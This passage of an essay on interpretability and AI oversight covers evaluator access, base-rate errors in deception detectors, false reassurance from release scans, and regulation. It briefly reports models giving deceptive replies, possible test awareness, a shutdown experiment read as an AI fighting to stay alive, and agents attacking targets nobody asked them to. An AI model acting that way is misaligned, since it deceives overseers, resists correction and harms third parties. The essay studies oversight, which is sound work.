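Outside evaluators often get more access than customers do, but usually not the access that the middle two rows require. METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses advanced models, had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1. It could send the model prompts and read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again relied on sending prompts and on information from the company.

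METR was assessing whether these models could speed up AI research, and this access suited that purpose reasonably well. METR could not have used it to recalculate the 43%, which comes from readings of the model's activations rather than from its written reasoning. METR also discloses that it drafted its summaries, gave Anthropic a chance to edit them, and then approved the final text.

The last row of the table is more important than it may seem. cheema noticed from the card alone that an estimate was missing. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the same card at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, as he has many others. A careful reader can point out a gap in the argument or a change in wording, but can't tell whether the company left out an embarrassing result from a better test.

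*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". As a remedy, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators work permanently inside each AI company, with access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to the plan immediately and had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

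Access like an employee's could presumably include activations. If it did, a few outsiders could repeat measurements such as the 43% figure and try the experiments that Anthropic left out. The public would still have to rely on someone's account of the results, but no longer only the company's. How much this improved oversight would depend largely on whether the company could edit what the evaluators published.

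So the second premise holds fairly well for open models, where inneratom-ai corrected one of Goodfire's figures within weeks. It doesn't yet hold for the strongest closed models, which worry people most.

### A detector that is almost always wrong

Suppose that the first two premises hold and a company publishes a checked result that anyone can understand: its detector reads the model's activations and catches 90% of deceptive replies. It also wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Most people would probably think that a flagged reply was very likely deceptive. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, however, 100,000 replies would produce these results:

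| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest replies | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All replies | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, which is 1.8%. In symbols, where s is the share of bad cases caught, f the share of good cases wrongly flagged and b the share of all cases that are bad:

chance that an alarm is right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

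With these figures, that is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995) = 0.018.

The detector is still useful because a flagged reply is about 18 times as likely to be deceptive as a reply picked at random, so an investigator should start with the flagged ones. If a second detector with the same error rates were added, both would flag 81 deceptive replies and about 250 honest ones, so about 24% of the replies flagged by both would be deceptive. This holds only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which would not be true of two descriptions of neighbouring activations by the same NLA.

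Catching more of the deceptive replies would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 100, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct, because nearly all its errors are honest replies flagged as deceptive. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest reply in 1,100.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. Wiblin's summary of the Nanda interview reports that probes identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a detector that correctly classified 99.9% of harmful requests and 99.9% of harmless ones would still be wrong in half its alarms. A detector that never raised an alarm would miss every harmful request and also be 99.9% accurate.

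A person can understand the claim that a detector "catches 90% of deceptive replies" without knowing how likely an alarm is to be correct. That also depends on how often the detector flags honest replies and how common deception is. The rate of deception is usually unknown.

### False alarm and false reassurance

A company could use the same table to write a frightening headline (5,085 replies flagged for deception) or a comforting one (only ten missed), and both would be accurate.

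False alarms make people slower to believe the next warning. Nanda told Wiblin that his team should tell decision-makers when a demonstration isn't frightening, so that they believe the team when one is. For example, if the Gemini shutdown experiment had been reported without the follow-up, it would have been a story about an AI that fights to stay alive.

False reassurance is most dangerous when someone is deciding whether to release a model. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and a scan catches 70% of flawed models and clears 95% of sound ones. A model that passes still has a 3.4% chance of having the flaw, which is well below 10%, but few people would call it safe. If the flaw takes a form the scan wasn't built to find, the scan might flag only 5% of flawed models, the same share as for sound ones. The chance would then still be 10% after a pass, but the report would look the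 same.

False reassurance seems worse for public oversight than a false alarm. An alarm usually leads someone to investigate, which may reveal the mistake, but after a clean result nobody has much reason to look again until something goes wrong. Developers also have more reason to publicise clean results than worrying ones, and outsiders can't see unpublished results. To its credit, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

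### Findings that people can follow but that don't last

Readers can understand a finding and still be misled if it later turns out to mean less than it seemed to. Nanda's example is the 2022 work by Meng, Bau and colleagues on editing facts in GPT models. They made a model state that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, and when someone asked how to get there, it gave directions to Rome. The result was memorable, could be understood without mathematics, and suggested that researchers could rewrite the facts stored in a model.

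Later research showed that the edit had probably drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, an edited model could answer "Rome". Nanda thinks the original work was valuable and its main lesson about models' internal structure still holds.

The difference matters for policy because a developer might want to publish a model's weights after removing what it knows about biological weapons. If the training has only suppressed that knowledge, people who download the weights can recover it fairly easily. A legislator who understood the Eiffel Tower result as well as most researchers did at the time could have concluded that removal was possible.

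For these reasons, the third premise has the weakest support of the four. In the experiments on explanations and trust, people often felt better informed without becoming better at noticing errors, and those studies rarely involved a model's internals. Opinion polls can record how many people are worried about AI, but not whether they are worried about the right things or whether interpretability influenced them. A useful study would show one group a model's behaviour and another group the same behaviour with a reading of the model's internals, then ask both to predict what the model would do in a new situation.

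### The "black box" as an argument for regulation

Amodei writes that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own systems work, and that they are right to be concerned. The phrase "black box" expresses that concern in two words, which makes it useful to anyone arguing for regulation. But it can mean at least three things:

- The company keeps the model's weights secret.
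- Nobody can explain what the numbers inside it mean.
- Nobody can predict what it will do in a new situation.

Nanda objects to the term "black box" because researchers who have a model's weights can see and change every number in it, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. But they don't know what most of the numbers mean. The objection applies to the first meaning of the term, a system whose internals can't be inspected. Closed models are still black boxes to outsiders in that sense, and a law could change this by requiring access, without any scientific progress.

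An argument for regulation that depends on the second meaning is fragile. Someone who supported regulation only because nobody could read neural networks might reasonably have changed their mind after seeing the October headline that AI was "not a black box". The third meaning gives a better reason to regulate. Better neuron descriptions do little to weaken that reason, because a model can have readable parts and still behave unpredictably.

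Governments can regulate something without knowing how it works. Regulators approve medicines based on trials, sometimes when nobody knows how the drug works. Sharkey and colleagues cite a similar criticism by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, that treating interpretability as the answer to problems such as unfairness can lead people to overlook solutions that don't involve it.

Amodei, who did more than most to publicise the opacity of AI, recommended in 2025 that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He did not recommend requiring companies to scan their models, because he thought the technique was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. The November 2026 system card suggests that disclosure alone can leave readers with a percentage they can't interpret.

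### What has changed developers' minds

If the fourth premise is right, public understanding of what happens inside models should influence companies and governments. The events of 2026 offer little direct evidence of this, partly because so much else was happening. Amodei said in September that he now wanted to slow the development of more capable models because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. In another 2026 essay, he wrote that the risks had become "undeniable", and his main example was what Claude Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity.

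These are all facts about what models did or could do, so anyone could understand them without looking inside a model. The same goes for Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

This weakens part of Amodei's 2025 argument. He expected opacity to make convincing evidence of danger hard to find, but some has since come from models' behaviour. Waiting for behavioural evidence is still a bad plan, because the next incident could be much worse. Internal evidence would be most valuable if it came first, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, when researchers found the problem before release.

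Companies can also act without visible public pressure. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

Amodei describes one way outside opinion influences developers. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies usually take much more interest in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei benefits if people believe this account, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.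 It also suggests that a few hundred well-informed people whom companies need could matter more than a modest improvement in everyone's understanding.

According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence has recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. His outline for American legislation in November has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and slower frontier development. Interpretability isn't one of them, though auditors with enough access could use it.

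Legislators who wanted to rely on interpretability would first have to decide what counts as success. Sharkey and colleagues noted in 2025 that governance plans rarely specify how anyone would use a mechanistic understanding of a model, and that the field had produced few tools that made the most advanced systems safer in practice. The point about tools is less true now that Anthropic uses them in its audits. Sharkey and colleagues also warned that researchers disagree about what interpretability is for and often fail to compare it with simpler methods. Both remain problems for a regulator, who would have to choose between paying for a scan of a model's activations and for additional ordinary tests.

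Investigating accidents is one use of an AI system's internals that doesn't depend on predicting anything. Investigators could have a complete record of the system's inputs and internal states, which investigators in other industries rarely get. They could use it to find what triggered the failure, search for other inputs that would cause the same failure, and build a monitor to detect future cases. Developers would have to keep those records and let investigators see them. A law could require this even while researchers still disagree about what the neurons mean.
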